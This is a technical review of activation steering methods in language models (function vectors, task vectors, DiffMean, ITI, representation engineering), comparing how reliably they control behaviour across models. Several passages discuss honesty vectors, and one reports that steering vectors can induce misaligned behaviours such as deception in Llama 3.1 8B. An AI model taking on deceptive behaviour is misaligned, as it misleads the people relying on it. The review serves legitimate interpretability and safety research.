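Function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models than in their base versions, especially when the base model did badly, and the advantage was largest with many heads. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that instruction training may spread information about the task over more of the network. Task vectors usually worked the same or worse after post-training, so it makes little sense to call a model "steerable" without naming the method. A change in few-shot accuracy alone would push recovery in the same direction for both methods, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

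"Steering off Course" also compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, hidden sizes, vocabulary sizes, types of attention, activation functions and context lengths. None of these separated the models that responded from those that did not. But the study reports no statistical test, and 36 models are too few to isolate a single cause when they differ in so many ways at once.

Yin and Steinhardt propose that the size of each head affects how well function vectors work. Function vectors failed to restore accuracy in Pythia 2.8B, whose heads have 80 dimensions, while models of similar size with larger heads did better. Da Silva and colleagues could hardly have detected this effect in their comparison, because all their models have heads of 128 or 256 dimensions. Head size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama 2 7B's heads have 128 dimensions and still had very low causal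 effects.

Da Silva and colleagues single out one exception, Gemma 2 9B, which Google trained by distillation, meaning that it learned to match the output of another model. In its early layers, the logit lens already gives the top token a probability of nearly 1.0, unlike in the other models. This difference is striking, but it concerns the logit lens, and function vectors did especially badly on a different model, Gemma 2 27B.

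The amount of training data may help explain the differences between models. It ranges from 300 billion tokens for Pythia 6.9B to 18 trillion for Qwen 2.5, and Da Silva and colleagues speculate that very long training changes how a model works internally. They did not test this for function vectors or task vectors, since they examined only logit-lens patterns in their OLMo checkpoint experiment.

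### What a single vector can hold

Later research has done more to explain why some tasks fail than why some models do. One problem is that a function vector encodes information besides the task. Opiełka and colleagues built vectors for the same task from open-ended prompts in English and French, and from multiple-choice prompts. The vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal, meaning their directions were almost unrelated.

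They then gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with translation into French and ended in "salty". The antonym vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts favoured French antonyms, and the vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Todd and colleagues had found that function vectors still worked across 20 prompt templates, although GPT-J's average fell to 40%. However, those templates differed mainly in labels and punctuation.

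Opiełka and colleagues also built a vector from attention heads that respond to the concept in any format. It favoured "sweet" in all three cases but had little effect on prompts without examples, so it can't replace worked examples either.

There may also be a limit on the mappings that one vector can express. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Dong, Jiang and colleagues argue that a task vector acts like a single example blended from all the examples in the prompt. They derive this for a simplified transformer, in which a blended input $x_v$ and a blended output $y_v$ give the prediction

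$$\hat y = W x, \qquad W = y_v x_v^\top$$

A matrix of this form has rank one, so everything it outputs is a multiple of $y_v$. Suppose the task runs in both directions, such as turning "a" into "A" and "A" into "a", so that $y = Wx$ and $x = Wy$. Both $x$ and $y$ must then be multiples of $y_v$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice must return $x$, so $c^2 = 1$. The matrix can therefore only copy its input or reverse its sign.

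Tests on Llama 7B fit the prediction. The task vector scored 91% on turning lower case into upper case and 99% on the reverse, but only 55% when the prompt mixed the two directions, compared with 100% for ordinary examples. It still worked for copying, at 98%, and largely worked for antonyms, at 73% compared with 83% for examples. Dong and colleagues liken antonyms to a reversal of sign.

Taken literally, however, the simplified model implies that every country gets the same capital, because every output is a multiple of $y_v$. In practice, task vectors often handle capitals well. The theory also doesn't explain the translation failures in the re-test, because those tasks ran in one direction only. On one-way English-to-French translation, Llama 7B scored 84% with the task vector and 83% with examples.

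Dong and colleagues' experiments on Llama 13B show more directly how much a task vector helps. Across five kinds of task, including the two-way ones, the model averaged 72% accuracy with a vector made from ten examples and no examples in the prompt. With ordinary examples in the prompt instead, it scored 73% with two and 82% with four. Adding the vector to the four-example prompt raised accuracy to 85%, and inserting a separate vector at every arrow brought it to 86%.

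## What does this imply for DiffMean, ITI and representation engineering?

"Steering off Course" gives good reason not to assume that DiffMean or ITI will work on an untested model, but it is weak evidence that they will fail there. Direct tests of the two methods are more informative. In those tests, behaviours that are easy to steer in one model tend to be easy to steer in others, but the size of the effect and the settings that produce it differ widely between models.

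### How far the inference goes

Representation engineering involves three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations that separates, say, honest answers from dishonest ones.
2. Moving the activations along that direction makes the model more or less honest.
3. The method controls honesty dependably, on nearly every prompt and in models that its inventors never tried.

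Da Silva and colleagues' results bear mainly on whether steering can control models dependably. Function vectors and task vectors worked well enough in many models to leave little doubt that a vector can cause a behaviour. But their results were uneven, which undermines the assumption, made in much representation engineering work, that a mechanism found in a few models exists in the rest.

Da Silva and colleagues' word-pair and multiple-choice tests included no contrastive vectors for traits such as honesty or refusal, so the results may not apply to them. Steering with such vectors may be easier, because an honesty vector only has to shift a model between two kinds of answer that it already gives, whereas a function vector has to start a task that the prompt doesn't mention. DiffMean's subtraction should also cancel the prompt format and anything else the two sets of examples share, whereas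 function vectors keep information about the format.

### Averages can hide reversed effects

Researchers have known since 2024 that DiffMean vectors can backfire. In that year Tan, Chanin and colleagues published *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, which covers 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about personality or opinions. They used contrastive activation addition (CAA), a popular version of DiffMean. The positive set pairs each question with the letter of the answer that shows the trait, and the negative set pairs it with the other letter. They added each vector at seven strengths $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how far the model preferred the trait answer $y^+$ to the alternative $y^-$:

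$$m(\lambda) = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

They measure steerability as the slope of the best-fit line through these points. If $m$ rises steadily from −1 at the lowest strength to 2 at the highest, the slope is 1. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

On several datasets, nearly half the questions had a negative slope, partly because of the answer letters. Tan and colleagues had made "A" the trait answer as often as "B", but many vectors still worked better for one letter than the other, and the favoured letter varied between datasets.

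An average can conceal all this. Suppose two vectors change the probability of an honest answer on 100 prompts as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Change on 70 prompts | Change on the other 30 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | +20 points | −10 points | +11 points |
| Vector B | +11 points | +11 points | +11 points |

The two vectors look equal in a paper that reports only averages, but vector A makes the model less honest on 30% of prompts. If the effects grow in proportion to strength, doubling vector A's strength raises the average to 22 points but also doubles the harm on those prompts.

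Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examines the problem on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Better training prompts don't seem to solve it. In the related workshop paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun and colleagues tested seven types of training prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual samples, and none was clearly best.

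These results are evidence against dependable control, but not against the claim that the vectors have a causal effect, since the vectors do change the model's preferences. The study also measured the logits of answer letters, and a negative slope may be too small to change the model's answer.

### Does a method carry over to a new model?

Tan and colleagues offer some evidence that steering does not depend mainly on the model. They ranked their datasets by steerability in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77. They concluded that steerability is "mostly a property of the dataset".

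The rank correlation that Tan and colleagues report shows only that the same behaviours are easy or hard to steer in both models. It would be 1.0 even if every vector had half as much effect in Qwen as in Llama. They also tested only two models and chose the best layer for each one separately. Their result is therefore compatible with Da Silva and colleagues' finding that the strength of steering varies between models.

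*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this variation can be. The study changed only the activations used to build the steering vectors, and searched for the best layers and strength each time. Its scores are averages over several ways of building a vector, including DiffMean. With activations from the last token of a prompt, steering succeeded 34% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, 51% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 59% on Gemma 2 9B (all instruction-tuned). With activations from the end of an answer that already showed the behaviour, success fell to 6% on Llama and 21% on Qwen, but only to 47% on Gemma, so this second method would have looked fairly good if tested on Gemma alone.

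The most useful comparison for ITI comes from *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), which used ITI as a baseline for its own method. The comparison measured the percentage of open-ended TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative. This measure avoids the length bias that inflated DoLa's multiple-choice scores. Representation engineering (RepE) is the method from Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper.

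| Base model | Unsteered | ITI | DiffMean (CAA) | RepE | Strengths tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 32.8 | 37.9 | 28.7 | 1, 20–23 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 36.9 | 47.3 | 63.2 | 36.1 | 1, 3–4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 53.6 | 61.0 | 43.9 | 1, 4–6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.8 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 65.3 | 1, 13–16 |

ITI gained over 10 points on Mistral and Llama, less than 4 on Falcon and almost nothing on Qwen. Qwen had less room to improve, but Falcon had the most. RepE hardly helped any model. DiffMean did better than ITI on all four, which agrees with *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), where mean differences beat classifier-based vectors on most tasks. Dalili and colleagues report the best result among the steering strengths they tried, so these figures probably slightly overstate the baselines' performance.

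Mistral's result also suggests that how well function vectors work on a model may not predict how well ITI works on it. Both methods use selected heads. A function vector for capitals needed at least 128 heads in Mistral, yet Mistral was one of the two models where ITI worked best.

The best strength depended on both the model and the method. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports an even wider spread across 150 concepts. Vectors from linear classifiers needed strengths over 20 times smaller on Llama 3.2 3B than on Qwen 3 1.7B or Gemma 2 2B. Some of this difference may come from scale, since a vector of a given length has less effect on a residual stream with larger values. A strength that works on one model therefore can't be assumed to work on another. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) calls the usual choice of strength "largely heuristic" and suggests finding the strength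 at which the output breaks down, then searching below it for the strongest effect with an acceptable loss of quality.

A steering strength that works well for one purpose can still harm performance on other tasks. Dalili and colleagues' DiffMean vector for truthfulness cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 49% to 16%. They then added a gate that weakens steering when a prompt looks unlike the training data. This restored maths accuracy to 49% and lowered the truthfulness score only from 61.0 to 58.6. Such side effects are therefore partly fixable, though the gate also needs calibration.

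### Where steering works well

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested DiffMean on tasks much like those in "Steering off Course". Nadaf calls the vectors function vectors, but each is the average residual stream over 15 few-shot prompts minus the average over 15 zero-shot prompts, with no selection of attention heads. The tests covered 12 tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral v0.3 7B.

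Average accuracy fell below the zero-shot level in at most 1% of cases, and the mean gain was 25 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy on past tenses and plurals was at least 82% on all six models. Most vectors also kept working when Nadaf reworded the prompt. On Llama's base version, rewording usually lowered accuracy by less than 10 points, although English-to-Spanish translation dropped from 83% to 66%.

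The 1% figure is less reassuring than it seems, because Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all layers and a range of strengths. At least one of those settings will nearly always be weak enough to leave a model about as accurate as before. Nadaf also points out that the average can be good even when steering has the opposite of its intended effect on some prompts.

Results varied between models as strikingly as they did in the re-test. On the task of naming a word's category, steering worked 9% of the time on Llama's base version and 90% on Gemma's. Capitalising a word worked 41 to 87% of the time on the Llama and Gemma models but less than 9% on both Mistral models. Steering did best on tasks where the model already had some success without examples, so the vectors seem to bring out existing abilities more than they add new ones.

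For personality and other traits, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, ran one of the broadest tests. They built DiffMean vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1 score how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
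| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting on traits, which are closer to what representation engineering is for, but did much worse where the model had to draw on specific knowledge. Even so, steered answers averaged 49 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and often lost track of the question. Careful tuning would probably reduce the damage, since the behaviours mostly peaked at low or moderate strengths while coherence kept falling as strength increased. The scores for misaligned behaviours measure how well steering produces deception and don't show that subtracting the vector would remove it.

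### Can a measurement predict success?

If steering can't be taken for granted on a new model, a cheap test beforehand would be valuable. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, propose a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the DiffMean vector, and each trace is the total variance of the activations in one of the two sets. If the averages are 4 units apart and each set has a total variance of 8, the ratio is 16/16 = 1. If each set has a total variance of 32 instead, the sets overlap more and the ratio falls to 0.25.

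This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with Tan and colleagues' measure of steerability across six instruction-tuned models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Vector length could explain some of that correlation, because a longer vector raises the ratio and, unless rescaled, also changes the activations more at any given strength. But the average cosine between the vector and the individual differences, which ignores length, did nearly as well. Braun had found the same kind of relationship in Llama 2 7B Chat. The evidence is correlational and comes only from multiple-choice questions.

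Bas and Novak, by contrast, found no relationship between the separation of their two sets and trait scores (r = −0.05), probably because they used the raw difference, which ignores the spread within each set. They also compared the separation with the final trait score, whereas Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how much the model responded to steering.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses a different predictor, the share of prompts on which the logit lens shows that a layer's top token is already the right answer. Across 24 groups of simple concepts and five models, the highest share at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. On factual concepts, steering worked only at late layers, such as layer 22 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Logit lens readings from Gemma also predicted which concepts would be steerable in larger Qwen and Llama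 models, which supports Tan and colleagues' view that the ranking of concepts by steerability carries over between models.

Nadaf's results seem to contradict this. The steering vectors worked best at early layers, typically 2 to 8, while the logit lens couldn't decode the answers until layer 22 or later. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the logit lens didn't decode the answer at any layer.

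The two researchers may simply have been steering towards different things. This is an inference, which neither of them tested. Billa steers towards one answer token, such as "France", and counts a success when that token becomes more likely. The same token is the target on every prompt, so the vector $d$ can raise its score directly through the output matrix (leaving out normalisation):

$$(h + d)W_U = hW_U + dW_U$$

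Adding $d$ should work best in late layers, where little later computation can alter its effect, and only if $d$ aligns with the output matrix. The logit lens roughly measures this alignment.

Nadaf steers towards a task, so the same vector has to produce Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan. Since it can't contain the answer, it has to start a computation that later layers finish, and so must enter early, before the logit lens can read an answer. Nadaf's other results fit this account. Even for tasks with over 90% accuracy, multiplying the vectors by the output matrix gave meaningless tokens. In one of Billa's own tests, a vector for refusal, which is a behaviour rather than a single token, worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model. If the inference is right, a poor logit-lens reading isn't a reason to abandon an honesty vector.

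The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because both the lens and steering passed the 10% threshold in 58 of Nadaf's 72 combinations. Differences in scoring may explain some of the rest. Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token. For capitals in Llama's base version, steering reached 88%, but the lens's best reading was 6%, at the last layer, where the lens should give the model's own next-token prediction.

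### Is steering better than a prompt?

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) presented SteerScope, the widest comparison of steering methods so far. It covered 23 methods on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2B and 9B parameters. Nineteen of them change activations, including DiffMean but not ITI, and the other four are two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. The comparison targeted up to 500 concepts, and the side effects included losses in fluency, knowledge, maths and safety.

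No activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than the better kind of prompting without causing more side effects overall. These are some of the results for the 2B model, on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

DiffMean had a third of the effect of prompting and did more damage. A-PSR, which learns its directions by training and adjusts the strength for each token, had a stronger effect than prompting but made answers much less relevant. Activation methods can therefore be useful when someone wants a stronger effect than a prompt gives and can accept less relevant answers.

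DiffMean might perform better with more tuning. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20 in both models, although one has 26 layers and the other 42. Both models are also from one family, so the results provide little evidence about whether a method works in others. The concepts came from a general list of features found inside Gemma, so the result may not apply to honesty. A model can easily follow a request to bring up a subject, but a request to be honest may have little effect if the model is already inclined to deceive.
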